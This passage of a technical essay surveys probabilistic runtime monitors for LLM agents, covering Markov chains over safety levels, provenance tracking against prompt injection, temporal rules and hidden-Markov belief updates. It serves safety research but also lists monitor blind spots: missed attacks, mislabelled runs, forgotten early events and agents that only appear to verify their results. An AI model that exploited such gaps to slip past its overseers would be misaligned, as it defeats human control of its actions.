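These pots follow simple rules. An agent built on a language model is harder to summarise because it chooses each action based on its *context*, which is the text it has been given, including instructions, messages, tool results and its earlier actions. Suppose the user said "don't forget the stove" before the agent went to the porch. In one run that is still the latest message, while in another forty messages about deliveries have come in since. ProbGuard's three bits are the same in both runs, but the agent's chance of going back to the kitchen may differ.

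Wang, Wei and colleagues describe the agent as choosing its actions based on the history of its interactions, but then simplify this to a Markov chain over three bits. The simplification is exact only if every context that produces the same bits also gives the same probabilities for the next set of bits, and there is no reason to expect that.

A language model is a Markov chain if its state is the whole context. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove that a model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context window of $K$ tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with roughly $T^K$ states, one for each possible context. Each new token moves the chain to a new context, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, they count about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions, compared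 with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text.

Most of those contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that about $T b^{K-1}$ are plausible, where $b$ is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. That is far fewer, but even if $b$ were only ten, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would allow more than $10^{2051}$ contexts. The context also covers only the agent. The water in the pot is part of the state too, even if the text never mentions it.

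An agent's memory is mostly text, which a monitor with access to the context can read. So when a monitor that uses a coarse state mispredicts what the agent will do, the usual cause is that the state leaves out relevant history. A designer can fix this without adding a sensor, but it is hard to decide how much of the text to keep.

### Why not keep everything?

Any process is Markov if its state is its entire history, because no other information about the past remains that could improve the prediction. In that sense, the Markov assumption never fails. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Hutter agrees that the full history is always a sufficient state but calls it "not very useful", because it is hard or impossible to learn how the surroundings respond to each history.

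ProbGuard estimates transition probabilities by counting how often the recorded runs left each state, which works poorly if each state is a full history. A run can't return to an earlier history, because its history only gets longer. Hutter's 2014 paper considers a single unbroken interaction, in which "no history ever repeats", so no method based on counting visits can work. Training on many separate runs helps slightly, since two runs can begin in the same way. But three predicates allow up to eight symbolic states, so there are up to $8^{20}$ different histories of twenty steps, about a billion billion, and thirty recorded runs cover at most thirty of them. For a history absent from the recorded runs, ProbGuard's smoothing would divide the probability equally among the possible next states. If there were four possible next states and one was unsafe, the estimated chance of a violation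 in the next step would be 25%, whatever the agent had been doing.

The pot is an unusually favourable case, because all its readings are the same and its history is just the number of quiet steps so far. Even so, there is least data where the danger is greatest. Of thirty recorded pots, about 26 get through three quiet steps, 15 get through five, and one or two get through ten, so an estimate of the risk after ten quiet steps would depend on those one or two pots.

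A useful state therefore has to merge histories. Hutter's condition for doing this safely is Kemeny and Snell's condition applied to histories, which requires all the histories that share a state to give the same probabilities for the next state. But a weaker condition is enough for a monitor. Hutter proves that a merged model can give the right values and the best actions without being Markov, provided that all the histories merged into each state have the same true values. Similarly, if all the histories merged into each state have the same risk, the model checker's equations still give the correct answer. An agent on the porch and an agent in the garage could then share a state if their absences were equally dangerous, even though they would go on to do different things.

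This makes the designer's task easier. For the pot, the next-step risk is 0.40 after ten quiet steps and never exceeds 0.5. A designer could give each of the first ten moments its own state and group all later moments into an eleventh. With enough recorded runs, the estimated next-step risk would then be off by at most 0.1.

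## Adding history to the monitored state

If the present state leaves out something about the past that affects the risk, the most direct fix is to add it. The whole history is too large to include, so designers add a small summary that the monitor can update using the summary's previous value and the latest observation. Flags, counters, running maxima and timers all work this way. A step counter would be enough to fix the monitor for the pot with three heat levels. The monitor still looks up a risk for its current state, but that state now includes some information about the past.

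### Remembering the worst so far

*SafetyDrift* uses running maxima. *Data exposure* is the most sensitive class of data the agent has accessed so far, on a scale that runs from none through public, internal and sensitive to credentials. *Tool escalation* is the most powerful capability it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network. *Reversibility* is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all. If the latest action has the values $d'$, $t'$ and $r'$, the update is

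$$(d, t, r) \;\to\; (\max(d, d'),\ \max(t, t'),\ r').$$

An agent that has read a password file therefore stays at "credentials" for the rest of the run, even if it opens only public pages afterwards. But for reversibility, the formula keeps only the latest action's value.

These three variables allow $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ states, and twelve rules sort them into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, a state that combines access to sensitive data with network use is critical, and adding an irreversible action makes it violated.

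A maximum shows that something happened, but not when it happened or how it relates to other events. Suppose an agent downloads a public web page, reads a sensitive file and then permanently deletes a scratch file. These rules would count that as a violation, even though the agent sent nothing to anyone.

The forecast uses only the five levels. From 285 recorded runs, the researchers estimated these probabilities for the next step:

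| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |

"Violated" is an *absorbing* state, so a run that enters it never leaves. Let $Q$ be the matrix of probabilities for moves among the other four levels, and $R$ the column of probabilities for moves from those levels into "violated". The probability of an eventual violation from each level is then $(I - Q)^{-1} R$, where the inverse matrix gives the expected number of visits to each level.

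The probability of eventually reaching a violation is 1 from every level, but only because the chain has no state for a finished task. *SafetyDrift* concludes from this result that every agent would eventually violate safety if left unsupervised indefinitely. Of the 90 recorded system administration runs, 4 ended in a violation.

The monitor therefore uses a fixed horizon. The probability of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$ is the entry of $P^h$ in row $i$ and the "violated" column, where $P$ is the full transition matrix. From the critical level, the risk within five steps is about $1 - 0.93^5$, or 30%.

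Reducing 60 states to five levels discards much of the information the maxima preserved. An agent that has only read a sensitive file and one that has saved internal data to a file are both at the mild level. If each then sends an email, the first commits a violation and the second stays at the mild level.

### Why "mild" looked riskier than "critical"

The chain gives a run at the mild level a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but a run at the critical level only a 29.5% chance. The ranking is backwards because the state leaves out the type of task. Violations occurred in every recorded run of research and communication tasks and 80% of data-handling runs, but in only 4% of system administration runs and 3% of code-debugging runs. The mild moments came disproportionately from the task types with high violation rates, while the critical moments came from all four types. An agent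 that administers a server can reach the critical level just by doing its normal work of handling credentials and running commands.

Some made-up numbers show how this reverses the ranking. Suppose that in communication tasks the five-step risk is 85% at mild and 97% at critical, and that in technical tasks it is 3% at mild and 5% at critical. Critical is riskier than mild in both kinds of task. But if half of all mild moments and only a quarter of all critical moments come from communication tasks, the average risk across all tasks is 44% at mild and 28% at critical.

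The researchers then fitted a separate chain to each category, and higher levels again had higher risks. In communication tasks, the five-step risk is 85.1% from the mild state and 96.9% from the elevated state. In data handling it is between 56% and 67% from every state, and in the two technical categories it is below 5% from every state. Unlike the pot's heat, the type of task was available to the overseer, but the pooled chain did not use it.

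### What the 72 test runs show

The data come from 357 runs, each 2 to 25 steps long, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet carried out 40 tasks, ten in each category, in a simulated environment. The researchers tested the monitor, with its separate chains, on the 72 runs they had not used for training. They compared it with a keyword filter and with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, which judged at each step whether the action was a violation.

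| Monitor | Violating runs caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 34 safe runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Judge, current action only | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| Judge, with the last three actions | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
| Markov monitor | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The Markov monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. Showing the judge the last three actions let it catch two more violations but also caused three more false alarms. Three actions may be too few, because the monitor typically fires three or four steps before the violation, when the run reaches the mild level. By then, the action that made the run risky can already be outside the judge's window. The judge was also asked a different question, not whether a violation was coming.

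A judge that sees the entire run can still misclassify it. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on detecting injected instructions, cites benchmark results in which even frontier models reach an F1 of only 76.7% when they classify whole runs as safe or unsafe.

Task category may explain the Markov monitor's score more simply than the monitor's memory does. The researchers gave each category and outcome its proportional share of the test set, so about 20 of the test runs should be communication tasks, all of them violating, and about 20 should be data-handling tasks, 16 of them violating. A rule that flagged every run in those two categories, whatever the agent did, would catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms, exactly matching the monitor's score.

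The estimated risks suggest this is no coincidence. *SafetyDrift* finds the best trade-off at thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. Every state in a data-handling task is above those thresholds, and every state in a technical task is below them. Every violating communication run must first pass through a level above "safe". The task category would then determine whether the alarm sounds, and the running maxima would affect only the timing.

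### Testing for memory

A *first-order* chain predicts the next state from the current one, a *second-order* chain from the last two, and so on. If the Markov property holds, looking further back should not improve the predictions. In *SafetyDrift*, however, the first-order chain predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time, the second-order chain 81.6% and the third-order chain 83.6%. A chi-squared test also rejected the first-order chain, with $p < 0.001$. Yet a monitor built on a second-order chain, whose 25 states are pairs of successive levels, had the same 94.7% detection rate and 11.8% false alarm rate as before.

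Both findings can be true because the test is about the next level, whereas the score is about whether an alarm sounds at some point in the run. A longer memory might raise a risk estimate from 85% to 95%, but the alarm would sound either way. If the task category already determines whether the alarm sounds, a better forecast of the next level is unlikely to change the score. Each detected run also adds 2.6 percentage points to the detection rate, so the test set is too small to show a smaller improvement.

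*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on estimating the reliability of agents, reproduces this pattern in a simulation. The researchers generated 15 sets of runs from a second-order process and fitted first-order chains to them. An order test based on the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a model's fit to the data against its number of parameters, rejected the first-order chain in all 15 cases. A second test, which compared the predicted and actual numbers of steps in successful runs, rejected none. So a first-order chain can predict the timing of outcomes correctly across many runs even when it is wrong about individual moves.

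That doesn't help much when an overseer is watching a single run. The coarse kitchen chain also gets the overall share of violations right, yet it gives a risk of 13% when the true risk is 80%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* accepts a chain only if it passes both tests. If it fails either, the paper recommends splitting the data, choosing new features or using a richer model. Splitting by task might account for some of the memory in the *SafetyDrift* runs, because the accuracy figures there combine all four categories and an agent's recent levels hint at which kind of task it is doing.

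Accuracy at predicting the next state is also a poor guide to what the state should contain. When the researchers removed data exposure from the state, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They attribute the rise to the overlap between data exposure and tool escalation, but a state with fewer distinctions is also easier to predict. For example, a monitor with only one state would always predict correctly but would be useless. The researchers kept data exposure because without it the monitor could not distinguish running code on public data from running code with access to credentials.

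Raising the order helps particularly little with long delays. In the kitchen, a third-order chain can distinguish the first and second minutes of an absence, but from minute three onwards the last three states are always "stove on, agent away". The estimated risk would be 13% at minute one, 17% at minute two and 21% from then on. With the threshold at 30%, the alarm would never go off before the violation.

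### Counting down to a deadline

A timer can track such a delay by adding one state per tick. Wang, Wei and colleagues use one in ProbGuard for rules of the form "whenever the trigger occurs, the response must follow within $K$ steps", or $\mathbf{G}(\varphi_s \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,K]}\,\varphi_t)$ in temporal logic. For example, once the light is green and the way is clear, the car must start moving within 100 control cycles (ten seconds).

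The timer is an *automaton*, a small machine that changes state according to fixed rules. It has $K + 3$ states: "idle", "violated", and a waiting state for each number from $K$ down to 0.

- If it is idle and the trigger occurs without the response, it moves to "wait $K$".
- If the response occurs while it is waiting, it returns to "idle".
- If the response does not occur, the number falls by one at each step.
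- If the response does not occur at "wait 0", it moves to "violated" and stays there.

(As printed, the automaton is one step too lenient. It reaches "wait 0" at the deadline itself and still accepts a response one step later. That hardly matters for a deadline of 100 cycles, but one of the traffic rules allows only two.)

ProbGuard combines this automaton with the learned chain in a *product*, whose states are pairs of a symbolic state $s$ and a timer state $q$. The symbolic state changes according to the learned probabilities, and the timer updates automatically in response. The rule then becomes "never reach a pair whose timer is violated", and the model checker can compute the probability of reaching such a pair as before.

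The timer adds states but no new probabilities to estimate, because the chance of moving from one symbolic state to another is the same whatever the timer shows. This reduces the data needed, but it also means that the product tracks only the deadline, and its forecast of the agent's behaviour is as memoryless as before.

For the illustrative agent in the kitchen, which always has a one-in-five chance of returning, that forecast is exactly right. But suppose the agent has a 40% chance of returning in each of the first three minutes and only 5% in each later minute, because by then it has started another task. A chain learned from many such absences would use the average chance, 27%, for every minute. After five minutes away, the product would compute a risk of $0.73^5$, or 21%, when the true risk is $0.95^5$, or 77%. With a threshold of 30%, the alarm would sound at minute seven instead of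 minute three. Estimating a separate chance of return for each minute would fix this, but the recorded runs would have to cover every minute well.

### Rules about the path and its data

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, start from the whole path. In their framework, a policy is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0, 1],$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is its path so far, $s^*$ is the action it proposes and $\Sigma$ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate policy $j$. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

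In the system Kaptein and colleagues outline, the overseer discards most of the path and keeps a few values for each task, such as the highest data sensitivity so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. They state that such a summary is exact for all their example policies, so in practice a policy on paths usually needs only maxima, flags and counters.

The shared record $\Sigma$ adds information that no single run contains. Suppose a bank must keep its advisory and trading work apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the overseer can detect the breach only by combining their records.

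The scores are harder to defend as probabilities. The framework combines them as $1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$, so ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined probability of 65%. That figure is correct only if the scores are accurate and the risks are independent. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current systems often treat the scores as measures of severity, and that calibrating them would take more labelled runs than exist.

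A summary of the path, such as a maximum, can show that an agent has read a secret, but not whether the secret influenced a particular email. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track this influence, or *provenance*, with a system called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and a similar rule tracks sensitive data. FORGE can then block an external email that is both tainted and dependent on sensitive data, however many steps lie in between.

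The graph's edges represent possible influence. FORGE treats each language-model call as dependent on every message in its history, so once an agent has read an untrusted document, everything it writes later in that conversation is tainted. The taint rule therefore works much like a flag within a single conversation. The graph is more useful when several agents exchange messages or when a policy checks where a particular argument came from.

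Palumbo and colleagues compared a coarse and a fine policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The coarse policy tracks information flow and refuses any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The fine policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its destination came from. Every agent in this table also used the benchmark's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

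| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, coarse policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, fine policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The finer history nearly doubles the number of completed tasks with about the same security. Even so, when nobody attacks the agent, it completes a quarter fewer tasks than it otherwise would. A list of allowed tools, which uses no history of the agent's actions, prevents fewer tasks from being completed but lets through more than three times as many attacks. Enforcement can also increase the number of completed tasks. When FORGE enforced an airline's booking rules on customer-service agents, their success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%.

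### Choosing the history and recording it

All of these devices require somebody to decide in advance which history matters. Palumbo and colleagues require a fixed policy before the run starts, and they note that if the graph is missing an edge, the policy can't account for part of what happened.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) leaves part of this decision to a language model, which lists what the task requires before the run. During the run, the monitor keeps a tally of how far the agent has strayed from its role, its goal and the available evidence. When every step used legitimate tools, the best single-step measure had an AUROC of 0.73, while scores for whole runs reached 0.97 to 0.99. The whole-run scores came from completed runs and a different method, so memory may not explain the entire gap. The monitor was less reliable when agents kept working after finishing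 the task or only appeared to verify their results. In those cases, detection depended on whether an outsider could see that the task was complete.

Adding history also multiplies the number of states. Two independent countdowns of 100 steps have $103^2 = 10{,}609$ combinations, and a second-order chain over the 60 detailed states in *SafetyDrift* would have up to 3,600 states. In *SafetyDrift*, about 200 runs were enough for the five-level chain, and the researchers expect more data to mainly help a 60-state model.

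A rule about history also needs a log that records that history. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied temporal rules to recorded runs from three safety benchmarks. None of the benchmarks records real timestamps, structured state changes or whether an action can be undone. Explicit approvals appear in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined and in only 8 of the 1,054 records from the other two benchmarks. A rule such as "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags nearly every payment, so its condition about earlier approval has little effect.

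History helped where the logs did contain relevant information. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that fired on every unapproved transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also fired on 44% of harmless runs. When Kekatos and colleagues limited the rule to transfers to payees that had not appeared in the account data, it caught 70.0% of attacks and fired on 24% of harmless runs. That is a difference of only five harmless runs out of 25, but a larger sample from many models showed a change in the same direction.

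No rule language can make up for events that the monitor never receives. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for temporal rules over an agent's whole run, cites the computer scientist Fred Schneider's result that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point in the events it observes.

Order tests can miss the same problem because they check only recorded variables. If all the recorded pots had been on the low setting, a pot monitor with a step counter would pass a test of any order and still underestimate the danger of the high setting.

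### Labels that share the monitor's blind spots

An evaluation can miss such failures if its labels come from the variables that the monitor tracks. In *SafetyDrift*, a run counts as violating when its data exposure, tool escalation and reversibility reach certain values, and the monitor bases its forecasts on levels computed from the same three variables. Suppose a file marked "public" contains a customer's medical history, and the agent emails it to a stranger. Data exposure stays at "public", so the evaluation labels the run safe and counts the monitor as correct for raising no alert.

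The labels can also count harmless runs as violations. The classifier records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it does not check what the email contained. An agent that removed every personal detail would still count as violating, and an alarm in that run would count as a successful detection. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks, which was 100%. The 94.7% figure therefore measures how well the monitor predicts violations of the twelve rules, which may differ from how well it predicts harm. The comparison was also unfair to the judge, because the researchers scored it against rules based on tool types, not on what an email contains.

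Labels from an independent source show which attacks a monitor missed. AgentDojo provides such labels by checking whether the attacker's goal was achieved, regardless of the monitor's output. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested never fired in 29.9% of successful attacks. They fired before the final harmful action in 52.4% of successful attacks, typically by a single tool call. On R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the same rules caught only 23.6% of the unsafe records, because most of the harm there came from what the agent wrote or disclosed, not from the type of action it took.

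## Estimating the hidden state from the whole record

Flags, counters and timers summarise what the monitor has observed. When the danger depends on something no sensor measures, such as the heat of the pot, the monitor can instead keep a probability distribution over the hidden states, called a belief, and average the risk over it. This requires a hidden Markov model of the system. Under that model, the latest belief contains everything in the record that helps predict the future, so the monitor doesn't need to store the record.

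### Predict, then correct

Let $b_{t-1}(s)$ be the probability of hidden state $s$ after the previous observation. The first step of the update moves this belief forward using the transition probabilities:

$$\tilde b_t(s') = \sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,P(s,s').$$

The second step takes in the new observation $z_t$. If $O(z \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_t(s') = \frac{O(z_t \mid s')\,\tilde b_t(s')}{\sum_u O(z_t \mid u)\,\tilde b_t(u)}.$$

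States that make the observation likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The risk of the whole history is then the average of the risks $r(s)$ in the individual states:

$$R(z_0, \dots, z_t) = \sum_s b_t(s)\,r(s).$$

A model checker can compute $r(s)$ in advance, so at run time the monitor only has to update the belief and take the average.

The pot with three heat levels starts at the lowest, so its first belief is (1, 0, 0). After one step the belief is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and after two it is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The risk is half the probability of the third level, or 1/8. The prediction for the third step therefore includes a 1/8 chance of a fire. A "normal" reading rules out a fire, so the correction scales up the other three probabilities to (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). The risk is then 3/14, which matches the earlier result from counting sequences.

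The monitor now also has a warning light, which it reads once, after the second step. The light is lit with probability 0.1 if the pot is on either of the first two levels and 0.6 if it is on the third. If the light is lit, the three levels get weights of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.15. These add up to 0.225, so the pot is on the third level with probability 0.15/0.225, or 2/3, and the risk rises to 0.333. If the light is dark, the weights are 0.225, 0.45 and 0.1, and the risk falls to 0.065.

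Averaged over lit and dark pots, the risk is still 0.125. The light makes no pot safer, but it separates pots that looked identical. Without it, a monitor with a threshold of 0.2 waits until the third quiet step and misses every pot that burns at step three. With it, the monitor fires in time for 60% of those pots. (A light that was equally likely to show on all three levels would leave the belief unchanged, however often the monitor read it.)

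### An antenna that rarely fails

Engineers used this recursion on hardware decades before anyone monitored AI agents. *Hidden Markov Models for Fault Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1995), a NASA patent, describes a monitor for the motors that point the antennas of the Deep Space Network, NASA's radio link to distant spacecraft. A motor fault shows up only indirectly, as a change in the sensor readings, and gusts of wind also disturb the antenna.

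In early 1991, engineers switched broken components into the control loop of a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, to get examples of faults. The faults were a failed tachometer and a short circuit in an electronic compensation loop. The monitor sampled the sensors 50 times a second and reduced each four-second window to 12 numbers. A small neural network, trained on about 150 windows per condition, estimated the probability of each condition from a single window.

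The network outputs the probability of a state given the window, but the correction step needs the probability of the window given the state. Smyth converts one into the other by dividing the network's output for each state by that state's prior probability. By Bayes' rule, the only remaining factor is the probability of the window, which is the same for every state and cancels when the belief is rescaled.

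The transition probabilities could not come from counting, because nobody had long recordings of an antenna failing again and again. Smyth derived them from trouble reports instead. If each step lasts $T$ and the mean time between failures is $\mathrm{MTBF}$, the probability that a working antenna is still working one step later is

$$a_{11} = 1 - \frac{T}{\mathrm{MTBF}}.$$

The antenna failed once every few days, while the monitor made a decision every few seconds. Smyth reports that without the Markov part, false alarms would make the method "completely impractical".

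Suppose, for example, that a window looks faulty 80% of the time when the antenna is broken and 4% of the time when it is working. A classifier that judged each window separately would raise 864 false alarms a day on a working antenna. Now consider a monitor that uses the whole record. If failures come every three days on average, or every 64,800 windows, one faulty-looking window multiplies the odds of a fault by 20 but raises the monitor's estimated probability of a fault to only about 0.03%. It takes four such windows in a row, or 16 seconds, to raise the estimate above 50%. A working antenna produces four in a row by chance only once every two or three weeks. The monitor would still detect most real faults within half a minute.

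The exact failure rate matters little here. If failures were ten times rarer than in this example, the monitor would need five faulty-looking windows in a row instead of four. In Smyth's experience, too, changing the transition probabilities typically affected only the time to detection, unless the conditions were almost impossible to tell apart.

The more important assumption is that errors in successive windows are independent once the state is known. Smyth checked the training data and found this reasonable for four-second windows. But if a minute-long gust made every window look faulty, the monitor would count that gust as fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

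A monitor can also wait for later observations before estimating the state at a given moment. Smyth notes that this reduces false alarms further, but it delays the estimate by the number of steps the monitor waits. That delay is fine for working out afterwards when a fault began, but the estimate can come too late for an overseer that has to prevent harm.

The belief covers only the states that the designer listed, so it cannot represent a new kind of fault. Smyth and Mellstrom (1993), in *Failure Monitoring in Dynamic Systems*, showed how to build such a monitor without any data from faults. In the patent's version, the model has two states, "normal" and "not normal". The designer estimates the distribution of readings in the normal state from recorded data, and assumes that in the other state every physically possible reading is equally likely. If a reading can range from 0 to 10, its density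 under "not normal" is 0.1 everywhere, so a reading whose density under "normal" is 0.001 favours a fault by a hundred to one. This would suit overseers of AI agents, which usually have many uneventful runs to learn from and few disasters. But if a fault produced ordinary readings, the monitor would still treat them as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Researchers later applied the same recursion to software monitoring. Junges and colleagues relate their use of beliefs to *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, a 2011 paper by Stoller, Bartocci and others about monitors that skip some of a program's events to save computing time. With a hidden Markov model, a monitor that misses an observation can still estimate the state by doing the prediction step without the correction.

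### Faults that depend on age

Smyth's formula gives a working antenna the same chance of failing in the next window whether its parts are new or ten years old. This comes from the Markov property. If a state repeats with probability $a$ at each step, the probability of staying in it for exactly $n$ steps is

$$a^{n-1}(1-a).$$

This is the *geometric distribution*, with a mean of $1/(1-a)$. Its most likely value is always a single step, and the time already spent in the state doesn't affect how much longer it will last. Smyth considers this plausible for many kinds of failure, and it may well be right for a random short circuit. It is a poor description of wear, fuel running out or water boiling away.

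Suppose a full pot takes 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 minutes to boil dry, each with probability 1/5. A model with a single "still wet" state and the same mean of ten minutes would give the pot a 10% chance of boiling dry in each minute that it is still wet. The model would predict that more than half of pots are dry within seven minutes, when none actually are, and that 28% still contain water after twelve minutes, when all are actually dry.

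A *semi-Markov model* gives each state its own distribution of durations. If $d_s(n)$ is the probability that state $s$ lasts exactly $n$ steps, the chance that it ends at step $n$, given that it has lasted that long, is

$$h_s(n) = \frac{d_s(n)}{\sum_{m \ge n} d_s(m)}.$$

For this pot, the chance of boiling dry is zero through minute seven, then 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100% in minute twelve. If the overseer knows when the pot went on the stove, it needs only a clock to look up these figures. If it doesn't, its belief must assign a probability to each combination of state and time spent in that state. Three hidden states that can each last up to twelve steps require 36 probabilities instead of three, but prediction and correction work as before.

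Splitting one state into several stages has much the same effect in an ordinary hidden Markov model. For example, the pot with three heat levels catches fire after six steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 steps, whereas a single state with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 5.5. The pot that boils dry in 8 to 12 minutes could be modelled as eight stages in a row, each ending with probability 0.8 per minute. The time to boil dry would then have a minimum of eight minutes, a mean of ten and a standard deviation of 1.6, close to the true 1.4. With either method, the designer has to know roughly how the durations vary, and runs that people always cut short after five minutes contain no information about minute ten.

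### When old observations stop mattering

The belief depends on the whole record in principle, but the effect of an old observation often fades, sometimes quickly. As an example, the table gives the next-step risk when the pot's warning light is read once, after the second step, and the pot then stays quiet.

| Quiet steps since the reading | Light was lit | Light was dark | No light |
|---|---|---|---|
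| 0 | 0.333 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.190 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.261 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.306 | 0.313 |

The gap between lit and dark shrinks from 0.27 to 0.05 in three steps, because any pot that stays quiet for long enough is probably on the third level, regardless of what the light showed. By then, not having the light reading would make little difference to an overseer.

Mathematicians call this fading *filter stability*. If there are finitely many hidden states and each can turn into any other in a single step, the influence of the starting belief shrinks at least geometrically, whatever the observations. Suppose somebody turns a burner from low to high or back with probability 0.1 at each step. With no further observations, information about its setting loses a fifth of its weight per step, and about a tenth is left after ten steps.

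Without such mixing, one early event can matter for the rest of the run. Suppose the hidden question is whether an agent copied a customer list into its private notes, and the prior odds are 1 to 20. At step three, a log entry appears that is ten times more likely if the agent copied the list than if it didn't. The odds become 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If no later evidence is relevant, the probability should still be 33% at step 500. A monitor that kept only the last fifty observations would return to the prior of just under 5%. A sliding window is therefore safe for hidden variables that keep changing but unsafe for permanent ones, such as a leaked password or a faulty thermostat.

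Discarding small probabilities from the belief is risky for a related reason. Junges and colleagues give an example in which the monitor rounds a state's probability down from 1/4 to zero, and the next observation is one that only this state could lead to. The monitor's belief then gives the observed record a probability of zero. They show that the error such pruning can cause in the estimated risk has no upper bound. An overseer that prunes to save time might drop exactly these unlikely but dangerous states.

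### Monitors proved correct in advance

Sometimes one observation makes everything before it irrelevant. In the earlier icy road example, the sensor reads "dry" only on a dry road, so each "dry" reading resets the belief. For a risk threshold of 1/4, a correct monitor doesn't need to compute probabilities at run time. It fires whenever the last two readings were both "icy", so it needs only three states.

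Van der Maas and Junges produce such machines automatically with a learning algorithm called L*, which builds a finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular record is unsafe, which the belief recursion can answer. The second is whether the current automaton is correct on all records up to a given length. A verifier checks this by searching the hidden Markov model for a missed or false alarm. If it finds one, the learner uses that record to improve the automaton. If it finds none, the automaton is provably correct for the model up to that length.

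Van der Maas and Junges prove that answering the second question is coNP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case efficiently. Their search still works on some sizeable examples. For a refuelling robot with 132 states, the search took six seconds to prove that a monitor missed no alarm on about $10^{22}$ possible records of up to ten steps. An airport monitor with 394 states took about 21 minutes to check for missed alarms and another eight minutes to check for false ones. Longer records are the main obstacle. Even with the three-state road model, a check that took under a second for ten steps took almost 21 minutes for 25 steps.

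The proof catches errors that testing misses. When random testing on up to 100,000 sampled records replaced the verifier, the learned monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. Accepting either verdict for records whose risk fell within a band around the threshold made the monitors two to five times smaller and sometimes sped up learning by orders of magnitude. This relaxation is sensible because few designers have a good reason to treat a risk of 29% differently from one of 31%.

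All these proofs take the hidden Markov model as given, so they offer no protection against a variable that the model leaves out.

### Behaviour without known probabilities

Some behaviour can't be given defensible probabilities. In the runway example of Junges and colleagues, a maintenance vehicle may be on the left, in the middle, or on the right of the runway. Whether it crosses depends partly on whether its driver has noticed the plane and been told to wait.

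Suppose first that the probabilities are known. The vehicle starts on the right and moves to the middle by the next step with probability 1/2. The perception software then reports "middle". The probability of that report is 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right, so the belief is now 9/13 for the middle and 4/13 for the right. If the next report is "left" and the plane is now close enough for an accurate reading, the vehicle is almost certainly clear of the runway.

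With unknown choices, the same reports support different beliefs depending on what the driver knew and did at each step. Junges and colleagues model this with a *Markov decision process*, a Markov chain with choices to which the model assigns no probabilities. A rule $\sigma$ for making those choices turns it back into an ordinary chain. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any such rule could produce:

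$$R(\tau) = \sup_\sigma \sum_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi \mid \tau)\, r(\pi_\downarrow).$$

Here $\tau$ is the record, $\pi$ is a possible path of hidden states, and $\pi_\downarrow$ is the state where that path ends.

The monitor can compute this by updating every belief that some rule could produce and keeping only the extreme ones, but their number can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues construct models with $2n+1$ states that need $2^n$ beliefs, so 41 states can require more than a million beliefs. The monitor can't keep only the beliefs with the highest current risk, because a belief with a low risk now may lead to the highest risk after the next few observations.

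They avoid this by turning the question into one a model checker can answer. The method makes one copy of the model for each observation in the record. A path that reaches the last copy in state $s$ goes on to "harm" with probability $r(s)$ and to "safe" otherwise. Any path that disagrees with an observation goes back to the start, as if someone kept rerunning the system until a run matched the record. The answer is the highest probability of ending in "harm", which a model checker can find in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the record.

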